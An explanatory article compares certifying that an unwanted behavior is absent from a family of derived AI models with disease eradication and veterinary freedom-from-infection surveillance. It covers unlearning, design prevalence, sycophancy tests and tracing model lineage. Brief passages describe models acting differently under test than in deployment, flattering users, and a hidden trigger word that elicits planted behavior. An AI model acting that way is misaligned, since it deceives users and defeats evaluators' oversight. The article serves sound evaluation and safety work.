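# Certifying That an Unwanted Behavior Is Gone From a Whole Family of Derived AI Models

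## What it means to certify that a behavior is gone

A certificate of absence is a formal statement that something once present in a population is no longer there. Health authorities have issued such certificates for diseases for more than half a century, mostly for single countries or regions. A similar question arises for AI models when developers find an unwanted tendency in a model, such as flattering users or writing code with security holes. They can try to train the tendency out, but by then other people may have built hundreds of models from the original, and any of these may have it too.

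A *behavior* is a tendency of a model to act in a certain way, described precisely enough that two judges would agree on whether a given output shows it. A *descendant* is a model made from another model, and the *family* is the original model and all its descendants, including private and undocumented ones. A *carrier* is a member of the family that still has the behavior, whether or not it is currently showing it. Certifying that the behavior is gone from the family means claiming that no carriers remain, on evidence that would persuade an outsider.

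### Four ways to make one model from another

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *weights*, which represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to each other and largely determine the model's output for a given input. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and post-training, which refines its abilities and behavior. No single weight represents flattery or bad code, so nobody can open the file and delete a behavior the way they would delete a paragraph.

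Pre-training is expensive, so most people who want their own model start from an existing one. A hypothetical family of models illustrates the four usual ways of doing this. Suppose a company releases Heron, an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights. When a user mentions a headache, Heron recommends one brand of painkiller, because disguised advertisements got into its training data.

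A hospital takes Heron and trains it further on its own clinic letters. This is *fine-tuning*, which continues training from the existing weights on new data, usually far less than the original training used. The letters never mention brands of painkiller, so nothing in them directly trains against the old habit. A hobbyist fine-tunes Heron to write detective stories. A third person likes both results and *merges* them, combining the weights of the two models into one without further training. The simplest method is to average each pair of corresponding weights, so a weight that is 0.30 in the hospital's model and 0.10 in the hobbyist's becomes 0.20 in the merged model.

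The merged model is too big for a phone, so someone else *quantizes* it, storing each weight at lower numerical precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16 and shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size.

Meanwhile, a startup sends Heron a hundred thousand questions, saves the answers, and trains its own small model, Wren, to imitate them. This is *distillation*, with Heron as the teacher and Wren as the student. Some of the saved answers named the painkiller, so Wren is trained to imitate those too, even though its file contains none of Heron's numbers and the two networks may have different shapes.

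Then the company discovers the flaw and releases a corrected Heron. Five descendants are still in circulation: the hospital's model, the storyteller, the merged model, its phone version and Wren. The correction changes none of them, and the company probably doesn't know that most of them exist.

### Control, elimination, eradication and extinction

Public health experts have argued for decades about how completely a disease must be gone before it counts as eradicated. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* collects four definitions of "eradication" from the literature. One requires the pathogen to be extinct, while another requires only that transmission stop within a specified area. In March 1997, the international Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases sorted the possible goals into five levels. Each level has a rough counterpart for an unwanted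 behavior in a family of models.

| Level | For a disease | Dowdle's example | For a behavior in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts bring the disease down to a locally acceptable level, and have to continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Carriers remain, but the behavior appears rarely enough to accept; filters and monitoring stay on |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of illness in a defined area; efforts have to continue | Neonatal tetanus | No model in a defined part of the family shows the behavior, though some may still carry it |
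| Elimination of infection | No new infections in a defined area; measures against a return have to continue | Measles, polio | No carriers in a defined part of the family, such as one company's products; checks on incoming models continue |
| Eradication | No new infections anywhere, permanently; measures can stop | Smallpox | No carriers in use anywhere; checks can stop |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None | No copy of any carrier survives on any disk |

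The difference between eliminating a disease and eliminating an infection is important for models. Newborns can stop dying of tetanus in a country where the bacterium still lives in the soil. Similarly, the company could filter the painkiller's name out of Heron's output. Users would no longer see the recommendation, but the weights would be unchanged, and anyone who downloaded them would get the behavior too.

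Strictly, to claim that a family has no carriers is to claim that the behavior is extinct, because the uncorrected Heron remains a carrier as long as a copy is archived. Public health efforts have never driven a human disease to extinction in this sense, and even the smallpox virus survives in laboratory stocks.

Elimination has to be maintained. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the definitions of malaria elimination, quotes a 1982 conference report that described elimination as "reversible by importation of infection from other areas". The Americas, for example, eliminated measles in 2016, regained their elimination status in 2024 after a lapse, and lost it again in November 2025, when sustained transmission returned to Canada. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their national status a year later. A regional commission had concluded that the same lineage of the virus had circulated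 in each country for 12 months or more, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). A company that had cleared the painkiller habit from all its products could similarly lose elimination by merging in one outside model that still has the habit.

The vocabulary has also drifted since 1997, always toward terms that claim more. In *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 55 strategy documents, mostly from the World Health Organization, and found nine kinds of goal for 27 infectious conditions. By the Dahlem definitions, six of the nine were forms of control, yet four of those six had "elimination" in their names, such as "elimination as a public health problem". Khawar and colleagues think this does harm, because funding and caution decline when people believe a disease is gone but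 it has only become less common. The researchers cite the return of tuberculosis to affluent countries in the 1990s.

### Machine unlearning and its ideal

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data, knowledge or behavior had never been part of its training. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which already considered something like a family of models. They used *lineage* to mean the whole network of data and models derived, directly or indirectly, from a piece of data. They wanted systems to forget the data together with its lineage, even when the lineage extended from one organization's systems into another's. Their method suited learning programs that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums, because such a program can forget an item by subtracting its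 share from each sum. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method doesn't work for language models, because each adjustment of their weights depends on all the adjustments before it.

The standard for judging unlearning is still a model retrained from scratch on the training data without the unwanted part (the *forget set*). *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes this model as the de facto gold standard, since a model that never saw the forget set is by definition free of its influence. Unlearning aims for the same result with less computation. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the output distribution p_u of the unlearned model that minimizes the distance D(p_u, p\*), where p\* is the output distribution of the retrained model.

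A stricter version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work, compares the weights themselves. Training involves chance, so retraining and unlearning each produce a spread of possible models. The definition requires that for every set R of possible models

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

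and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a property that 20% of retrained models have can turn up in at most about 22% of unlearned ones.

Under this ideal, a Heron retrained without the disguised advertisements would presumably still name the painkiller now and then, because ordinary web pages do. More generally, Triantafillou and colleagues note that a retrained model may get some of the forgotten examples right by generalizing from the remaining data. A model that refuses all talk of headaches suppresses too much to meet the ideal, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that common scoring methods reward such blanket refusal.

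The ideal is harder to apply to a behavior than to a list of documents. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish undoing the effect of particular examples, which they call "untraining", from removing everything those examples represent, for which they reserve the word "unlearning". For unlearning in this sense, the reference is a model whose training data contained no instance of the behavior, and they concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify every instance. If the company finds 900 of the disguised advertisements and misses 100, a Heron retrained without the 900 may still push the painkiller. Yoon and colleagues instead use "unlearning" only for deleting a specified data set. They consider removing a behavior a matter of policy, because someone has to decide where the behavior begins and ends. Both groups judge success against a stated reference model, and a certifier needs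 one under either definition.

The reference is much harder to obtain for a family of models. The clean counterpart of the phone version is the model that would have resulted if the company had trained Heron without the advertisements and everyone downstream had then repeated the same fine-tuning, merging and quantizing. Nobody can run that experiment when some of the steps are private or undocumented.

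Most methods do not retrain the model. Ren and colleagues divide them by intention into those that try to remove what the model learned and those that accept that the model still encodes it and only restrict the output. A model treated in the second way still carries the behavior without showing it, and the behavior may return. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which rephrased questions, a little fine-tuning or quantization brought back supposedly forgotten content. Fine-tuning and quantization are also two common ways to make a descendant.

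### Evidence for an absence

Testers can't directly observe that a behavior is gone, only that it didn't appear when they tested for it. Suppose a tester asks Heron about headaches a thousand times and never sees the brand name. The strength of this evidence depends on the *test sensitivity*, which is the probability that the test would catch a model that has the behavior.

Suppose that a descendant has a 50% chance of being a carrier before testing, and that the test never flags a clean model. If the test catches 90% of carriers, a negative result lowers that probability to about 9%. If it catches only 5% of carriers, a negative result lowers the probability to about 49%, even though the tester can just as truthfully report finding nothing.

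Running the same test more times does not necessarily help. Some behaviors appear only when a particular input or condition, called a *trigger*, is present. If Heron recommended the painkiller only to people writing in Portuguese, a test with a million English questions would have a sensitivity of zero.

Dowdle lists three main indicators that a disease can be eradicated: an intervention that interrupts transmission, adequate diagnostic tools, and the lack of a reservoir outside humans. The diagnostic tools have to be sensitive enough to detect infection "that can lead to transmission" and simple enough for laboratories with very different resources to use. For models, this would mean a test that detects even faint traces of the behavior if a model with those traces could still pass it on, and that both small and large companies could run.

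### Where the comparison with disease holds, and where it breaks

Much of the comparison holds. A behavior passes from one model in a population to others and can go undetected in a model that carries it. After it is eliminated, it can return from outside the population. Certifiers cannot examine every member of a large population, so they have to rely on samples and on what they know about exposure.

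The biggest difference between the two cases is that waiting alone can provide evidence that a disease is gone, but not that a behavior is gone from a family of models. Many infections die out unless they spread to new hosts, because each patient recovers or dies. Smallpox had an incubation period of 14 to 17 days, and Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, gives two years as the minimum wait between the last case and certification, which is more than forty incubation periods. A weight file does not change while it sits unused. If nobody opens a copy of Heron for two years, it will still recommend the painkiller afterwards, so the lack of incidents in those years is no evidence that the behavior is gone. Latent infections such as tuberculosis are closer to the situation with models. Smallpox was about as far from it as a disease can be, since by Breman's account it had no symptomless carriers and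 produced a rash that the public could recognize.

Anyone with a model's file can copy the model exactly, which is impossible with a patient. This both helps and hinders certification. A tester can retrain one copy, damage another, and compare both with an untouched third. If two files match bit for bit, a result for one holds for the other, and comparing short digital fingerprints is enough to check the match. But a single forgotten backup can also restore a model with the behavior on any number of machines, even years after people have stopped looking for it.

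A model can also answer millions of test questions, whereas a patient will tolerate only a few swabs. But models, unlike the measles virus, can behave differently under test than in use, which reduces this advantage. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Finally, a behavior has nothing quite like a virus's genome. The measles commission could establish that one lineage had persisted in each country and that the cases were not a string of separate importations. When the painkiller habit turns up in a new model, it may have come from Heron by any of the four routes, from the same advertisements, or from web pages where people had posted Heron's answers. Those pages and advertisements are a reservoir outside the family. Dowdle does not treat a reservoir as an absolute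 barrier if an intervention can reach it. But to decide whether a new case belongs to the family, certifiers have to rely on a written description of the behavior and any records of who built which model from what.

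## Stating the claim: which behavior, in which models, at what level

Suppose the company behind Heron announces that "Heron no longer promotes painkillers". If the phone version then gives a user in Brazil the brand name, the company can answer that it meant only the corrected Heron, that it meant only answers in English, or that one mention isn't promotion. Evidence can't really support an announcement this vague, because the company could explain away any counterexample.

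Veterinary authorities have worked on this problem for about four decades because countries want proof that a trading partner's animals are free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a surveillance program must set in advance. The *case definition* gives the criteria for a positive case. The *reference population* is the set of animals the claim covers, and the *period* is the time for which it holds. The *design prevalence* is the smallest share of infected animals the program is designed to detect.

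A claim needs a design prevalence, a specified proportion that the affected share must be shown to fall below, because no sample can show that the share is exactly zero. Under the World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, a country demonstrates freedom from an infection by showing, at a chosen level of confidence, that the infection, "if present, is present in less than a specified proportion of the population". Statistically, the evidence has to reject the hypothesis that the infection is present at or above the design prevalence. A program that tested almost no animals cannot reject that hypothesis, even if it truthfully reports finding no cases.

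A European Union rule on the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can kill people, specifies all four. Each year, countries that claim to be free of the parasite must test enough wild host animals, such as foxes, to have a 95% chance of finding it if 1% of the animals carry it. The testing must span 12 months and use a method of known sensitivity. Rusinà and Zancanaro (2026), in *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*, checked the reports from Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway. Every report met the requirements, and none recorded a positive animal.

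### What counts as a case

For Heron, the case definition must specify whether the brand name counts when the user brought it up, or when it is one of five products in a list. OpenAI had to make similar decisions about a harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. When OpenAI searched its training data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A test that counted only goblins would have passed a model that used trolls instead.

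The definition also has to specify the test conditions. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures by GPT-5.5, and published a command for running the tool without it. With the instruction in place, a tester might find almost no goblins in the output of a model that is still a carrier. Testers therefore have to turn off filters and added instructions to determine what the model itself carries.

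Flattery (*sycophancy* in the research literature) is much harder to define. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) compares the common ways of measuring it and finds that each one defines it differently. Some testers give the user a background and opinions and see whether the model's answers shift to match. Others ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model abandons a correct answer. The choice of test can determine whether a model seems to have improved. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three flattery tests on the same models at successive stages of training. In Tülu 3, an open model, the training after instruction tuning made the model give in to pushback less often, by 5.2 percentage points, but agree with the user's opinions more often, by 8.7 points.

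Even within one test, the measured rate of a behavior can depend on the wording of the prompts and the choice of judge. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), scripted objections that named the answer the user favored made models follow the user more often than objections that didn't, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points depending on the model and setup. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026), three AI models graded the same answers for flattery, and the rates they measured differed by up to 45 points in the least certain conditions.

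Before testing any models, a certifier can check whether a definition is precise enough by having several people rate the same outputs and measuring their agreement. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), pairs of raters reached a kappa of 0.86 to 0.87 on whether an answer was sycophantic, but only 0.35 to 0.46 on how to classify the drift in the model's reasoning. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters scoring the severity of flattery on a four-point scale gave the same score only 53 to 55% of the time, though they rarely differed by more than one point. A certificate could probably rest on the yes-or-no question about answers, but it couldn't rest on a severity score, at least if one point decided whether a model passed.

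Finally, the definition has to cover doubtful results. Baron, Vepkhvadze and colleagues (2026), in *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, tested blood from about 6,500 sheep and goats in Armenia and Georgia for antibodies to a viral disease and found them in 23 animals. None of the 23 had viral RNA in its blood, and those that inspectors could still find showed no signs of illness, so the researchers counted them all as negative. This seems reasonable, since bought animals may have been vaccinated or exposed elsewhere. But under WOAH's rules a single real case normally voids a claim of freedom, so a definition based on antibodies alone would have reversed the result. If one descendant of Heron names the painkiller once in ten thousand answers, the certifier needs a rule, written beforehand, for deciding whether that is a case or the sort of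 stray mention a clean model also produces.

### Which models, and when

WOAH distinguishes the *target population*, about which the certifier wants to draw a conclusion, from the *study population*, which supplies the data. When the two differ, the certifier has to justify applying the results to the target population. Baron and colleagues sampled 3 of Armenia's 11 provinces, chosen because they lay near outbreaks or infected countries. Their results strictly hold only for the places they sampled, although they argue that the rest of the country is at similar or lower risk. A claim can also explicitly exclude an area, as Norway's tapeworm claim excludes the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard.

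A certifier can often make an honest claim about only part of a model family. "All descendants of Heron" includes private models that only their owners can sample. "All models on a certain hosting site whose publishers name Heron as the parent" covers fewer models, but an outsider can check it. The claim also has to state whether it counts distinct models or copies. If a thousand people hold identical copies of one file, the certifier has only one model to test, but a thousand people are exposed.

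The claim needs a period even though weight files don't change, because new models can join the family and a company can replace the model behind an online service without changing its name. Georgia's experience shows why the dates matter. Baron and colleagues found no virus there in 2019 and 2020, but in 2024 the disease broke out in a flock of 1,700 sheep. The virus resembled strains from China and Mongolia more than the one from Georgia's 2016 outbreak, which suggests a new introduction. The 2024 outbreak contradicts an undated claim that "Georgia is free of the disease", but not one limited to 2019 and 2020.

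### Design prevalence at two levels

The European Food Safety Authority explains design prevalence with an example in its *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. With a design prevalence of 10%, the program has a probability above 95% of finding a case if at least a tenth of the animals are infected. If it finds none, up to a tenth could still be infected.

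Many animals in an infected herd may be healthy, so veterinarians often set two values, the share of herds that are infected and the share of animals infected within such a herd. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* works out sample sizes for a cattle disease. If 5% of herds are infected, and 30% of the animals in each infected herd have the disease, inspectors need to sample 9 animals in each of 62 herds to detect it. If 30% of herds are infected, 9 herds are enough.

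Each model is like a herd, and its answers are like the animals in it. Certifiers therefore have to specify both what share of the family are carriers and how often a carrier shows the behavior. If carriers name the painkiller in 30% of their answers about headaches, asking nine questions will expose a carrier about 96% of the time. If they name it in one answer in a thousand, asking a hundred questions will miss a carrier about 90% of the time.

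The way testers collect answers can hide a behavior completely. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question because a model that gives in to the user 20% of the time will not do so in its most likely answer. A tester who recorded only that answer would measure 0%. The rate also depends on the setting. The "Nerdy" personality that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. A claim that a carrier shows the behavior in "at least 1% of answers" therefore needs to specify the setting and how testers collected the answers.

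A claim can set a strict or loose limit on the share of carriers in the family, and the choice changes what the same data appear to prove. With a design prevalence of 5% of animals, Baron and colleagues estimated an 85.9% probability that a typical Armenian community was free of the disease. With 1%, the same blood samples gave 58.9%. For Georgian municipalities, the figures were 99.7% and 76.3%. Certifiers have to choose the limit before they see the results, because otherwise they could loosen it to improve a disappointing certificate.

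Hénaux and Calavas (2017), in *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country*, explain that a lower design prevalence requires more surveillance but leaves less disease to eliminate if it does turn up. The law sometimes provides a starting point. A country keeps its official brucellosis-free status as long as at least 99.8% of its cattle herds are free, so Hénaux and Calavas evaluated French surveillance at design prevalences of 0.1% and below to leave a margin. This rule is unusual in tolerating a few infected herds. The tapeworm countries must be able to detect infection at a prevalence of 1%, but they are not allowed infection up to that level, and WOAH's general rule is that a case at any prevalence voids the claim. A certificate for models should state whether it tolerates a few cases or is voided by any case.

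Models call for a lower design prevalence than contagious diseases do. Veterinarians set this value at the level an infection would be expected to reach if it were present, which is sensible because infections spread. Models don't pass behaviors to each other by sharing a server, so one carrier of the behavior among 5,000 models can remain the only one for years, until somebody builds the next generation from it. In a small, fully listed family, the certifier can set the value at a single model, as Baron and colleagues set theirs at one infected community among the 99 they sampled in Armenia. In a large family, that would mean testing nearly every model, which would hardly be worth the effort for a mild behavior. But a 1% threshold in a family of 5,000 allows 49 carriers, and one of them could be the most downloaded model. A sensible compromise would be to test each of the most widely used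 models and apply the percentage only to the rest.

### Four strengths of claim

"Gone" can mean four different things about a single model. The claims below run from weakest to strongest, and each includes the ones above it.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would refute it | Purpose for which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior does not appear in ordinary use | A confirmed case in a normal conversation | A harmless habit in a product whose developer keeps the weights and can correct it later |
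| Determined testing does not bring it out | Any prompt that produces it more often than in a clean model | An online model that hostile users can question but not retrain |
| The model does not quickly relearn it | A brief retraining after which it returns faster than a clean model would acquire it | An open-weight model, or any model that others will build on |
| Nobody can distinguish the model from one that never had the behavior | Any reliable difference between the two | A promise that certain data no longer influence the model, for instance after a legal demand for deletion |

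The claim about ordinary use covers only the behavior a model shows, so a model that still carries the unwanted behavior can meet it with a good filter. For a family, the claim about relearning is usually the important one, because many descendants are made by fine-tuning. A Heron model that passes every test question but shows the painkiller behavior again after an afternoon of training on clinic letters is not safe to build on.

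Indistinguishability also uses the retrained model as its reference. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) count an unlearned model as equivalent to the retrained one if the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a set of test inputs is at most a small tolerance ε. Because this definition depends on the choice of inputs, a model with a triggered behavior can pass if none of the inputs contains the trigger.

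Yu and colleagues also show that some common unlearning methods can't reliably meet this standard. They study methods that use only the data to be forgotten, such as gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting those data. For a simplified linear model, they prove that if two models learned the same data sets in different orders and then undergo the same unlearning, their predictions eventually diverge exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. After enough steps, at least one of the two must be further than ε from the retrained model.

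Experiments with language models supported the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same four data sets in different orders, then applied the same gradient ascent to each. The average log-probability of the targeted answers fell by 14.9 in one copy and by only 2.9 in another. The result doesn't apply to methods that also use the data to be kept. But Heron's descendants have different training histories, many unknown, so a cleaning method that works on one may fail on another.

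### Which behaviors can be certified at all

Smallpox was unusually easy to certify as eradicated. It caused a visible rash and had no silent carriers, and Breman also notes that only humans harbored the virus. Survey teams looked for fever and rash and for pockmarked faces, especially among schoolchildren. They also kept registers of rumors and offered rewards for reported cases, which works only if the public can recognize the disease.

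Polio is harder, because only about 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis. *Surveillance optimisation to detect poliovirus in the pre-eradication era* (O'Reilly, Grassly and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doctors and laboratories in England and Wales had about a 0.3% chance of detecting any single wild poliovirus infection. If the virus was circulating at the design prevalence, they had a 9.6% chance of noticing it in a given month. Monthly sewage sampling at four sites would raise this to 27%, because sewage contains virus from people who never fall ill. For models, the closest counterpart to sewage sampling is a test that detects a behavior the model has but doesn't show.

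WOAH's rules reflect this difference. A country can claim freedom without a special survey if it has had no cases for at least 25 years, but only if the infection usually produces identifiable signs. For at least the last ten of those years, it must also have had a working warning system and no vaccination against the disease. Similarly, a lack of complaints about a model is evidence that a behavior is absent only if users would notice the behavior and no filter has been hiding it.

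The goblins are the closest case to smallpox, because users and employees noticed them and searching for a short list of words finds most cases. Unlike smallpox, they have a reservoir, since plenty of ordinary text contains goblins, so the certificate would have to set a maximum rate for stray metaphors rather than promise zero. It could probably reach the strength of determined testing with modest effort.

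Now suppose that Heron recommends the painkiller only when the user's message contains a certain nonsense word. The behavior is clearly defined, since judges would agree on every case. If the certifier knows the word, a few questions per model are enough to test for it. If not, models with the behavior seem normal to every user who doesn't know the word either, so years without complaints are no evidence that the behavior is gone. This makes it harder to detect than polio, which causes recognizable symptoms in a few patients even when nobody is looking for it. A certificate could cover only the triggers that testers knew about or the kinds of input that they searched.

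Flattery, by contrast, is something users see all the time, but raters disagree about its finer grades, and almost any training data can be a source of it. Yang and colleagues found that pre-trained models not yet taught to act as assistants already scored between 41% and 78% on the three flattery tests. An unrelated new model would therefore be likely to have it too, and no model that never had it is available for comparison. In Dahlem terms, a certifier could support a claim of control, such as "gives up a correct answer under this scripted objection less than 5% of the time", but a claim that flattery is gone from a family would have no definite meaning.

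### Prescribing tests or prescribing confidence

Authorities can write a standard in two ways. An *input-based* standard prescribes the work, such as which tests to run, on how many animals and how often. An *output-based* standard prescribes the result, such as a 95% chance of detecting infection at 1% prevalence, and leaves the method open. Meletis and colleagues favor output-based standards for comparing countries whose programs differ, though they note that European rules on cattle diseases are often input-based.

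To monitor brucellosis in cattle, France requires farmers to report every abortion and requires annual tests of every herd, as well as tests of some purchased animals. Hénaux and Calavas estimate that this surveillance costs 14.9 million euros a year. They modeled 19 alternatives and found several that would detect the disease at least as well while screening only a fifth of the population, for 20 to 61% less money.

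The tapeworm rule is mainly output-based. Northern Ireland counts worms in fox intestines, Ireland looks for the parasite's DNA, and Finland tests raccoon dogs as well as foxes. Their results are still comparable because each country has to reach the same confidence at the same design prevalence. The rule also prescribes some inputs, including the 12-month sampling period and the use of one of two test methods or an equivalent.

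For models, "run these three benchmarks and publish the scores" is an input-based standard. Auditors can check compliance easily, but developers can train their models to pass those benchmarks, and questions that suit a large chatbot may not suit Heron's phone version. An output-based standard avoids both problems. But nobody can calculate the confidence without knowing how often the tests miss a carrier, and if that rate is guessed too generously, the calculated confidence will be high even when the testing was poor. Until testers have measured those rates for a given behavior, a mixture like the tapeworm rule seems best, with a required confidence and a minimum set of tests.

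### The claim written out

The company's announcement that "Heron no longer promotes painkillers" could become the following:

> This claim covers every distinct weight file on the hosting site that its publisher had listed by 31 May 2026 as derived from Heron 1.0. A file is a case if the model recommends the advertised brand in at least 1 in 100 answers to any set of headache questions in the attached plan. The user names no brand in any of these questions. The plan varies the wording, the language and the kind of user. Testers removed all filters and any added instructions but did not retrain the models. Testing ran from 1 June to 31 August 2026 and found no cases. If 1% or more of the files were cases, it had at least a 95% chance of finding one. Any confirmed case among these files voids the claim.

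The threshold of 1 in 100 works only if clean models name the brand much less often than that, so the plan should report their rate. If the phone version is on the list, the Brazilian user can now check the company's work by asking that version the plan's Portuguese questions a thousand times and counting how often it recommends the brand. Thirty recommendations would be strong evidence of a case, and a confirmed case would void the claim. If the behavior returned only after someone had retrained the model, the claim would stand, because the company never ruled that out.

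## Listing the members of the family

If a certificate covers only the models whose publishers name Heron as the source, it leaves out the hospital's private model, Wren, and every public model whose publisher didn't name a source. To certify anything about these, the certifier has to find them or at least estimate how many there are.

### What publishers declare

On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, publishers can add a metadata tag that identifies a model's parent and records whether they made the new model by fine-tuning, merging, quantizing, or training an *adapter* (a small file of extra weights that modifies the parent). The tag is optional, and nobody verifies it.

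In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these data for 1.86 million models and used the tags to build family trees. The tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members in five generations. The original model had 18 children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized versions. Only two of the fine-tunes had children. Elsewhere on the site, the longest lines of descent reached nearly 40 generations.

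Most lines of descent are far shorter. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of language models were one step from the original and just over 5% were at least five steps away. Families can still be very large, and the connected group around the popular model Mistral-7B had 17,500 members. Over 99% of quantized models had no recorded children, so a certifier short of time can trace the descendants of fine-tunes and merges first.

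The number of recorded links between models depends heavily on which kinds of link are counted. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports 3.02 million lineage relations of all kinds for a July 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million models. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links made by fine-tuning alone. Anyone listing a model's descendants should therefore state which kinds of link they followed.

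To list Heron's declared descendants, the certifier starts with the models that name Heron as a parent, then finds the models that name any of those, and repeats this until no new models appear. The certifier should follow links only from parent to child. A merge of Heron with an unrelated model descends from both, but the unrelated model's other children don't descend from Heron. If the certifier followed links in both directions, the list could eventually include most of the site's models, since Laufer and colleagues expect that merging may one day connect nearly all of them.

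Some links point to models that are no longer available. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues identified 33,870 models that others had used as a source, and 1,612 of them were no longer on the site. Deleting one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, broke 3,038 references. Taking down a flawed model makes its descendants harder to trace unless some record of it stays up.

Derived models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. Publishers can describe a model in a *model card*, a free-text page about its training, uses and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Licenses are also a poor guide to descent, because about 15% of children had a different license from their parent, sometimes one that the parent's terms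 seemed to forbid.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues reported that fewer than 30% of the models on the site had a listed parent. Some of the rest have no parent, but many probably do. Cebrian found no recorded parent for about 60% of models that handle both images and text, although many such models reuse an existing language model as a component.

People use only a fraction of these models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, and the remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Because the site's data often lacked a model's derivation and other details, they paid trained annotators to record these by hand for 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. A certifier could do the same for the most popular models that might descend from Heron.

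But a rarely downloaded model can still matter if the models derived from it are widely used. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that half of the models with children had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models, so the version of Heron that most people use may not come from Heron's developer.

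### How far a flawed model travels

Public security warnings are one way to measure this spread. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They searched for these models in four places.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What used them |
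|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages on GitHub | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Declared children on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Only the 419 children are new members of a family. The code and the applications mostly run the flagged model itself, though each repository's owner has the model and could have fine-tuned it privately.

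Four of the flagged models accounted for about half of the 419 children, while more than 99% of the flagged models had no declared children. One of the four, a small text classifier called distilbert-student, had 24 children and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 web applications. Most of its children had never been scanned for the flaw. A popular model like Heron would presumably be more like distilbert-student than like the average flagged model.

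These figures measure how widely people reuse flawed models, but not how often a behavior survives reuse. The flaws were in the files or the network's structure. Some disappear when someone saves the weights in a safer format, as the makers of four of the 24 children had done. Saving Heron in a new format would not remove the painkiller habit. The count of 419 is also a minimum, because Nguyen and colleagues relied on the same optional tags.

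### Inferring parentage from weights

When a publisher doesn't name a model's parent, the model's weights often reveal it. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately from scratch have weights that are far apart even if they share an architecture. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduces MoTHer, a method based on this difference.

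MoTHer first measures the distance between every pair of models by calculating the Euclidean distance between their weights in each layer and averaging over all layers. It then groups models that are close together into the same tree. In a test tree of 21 models, the distance between two models had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child steps between them.

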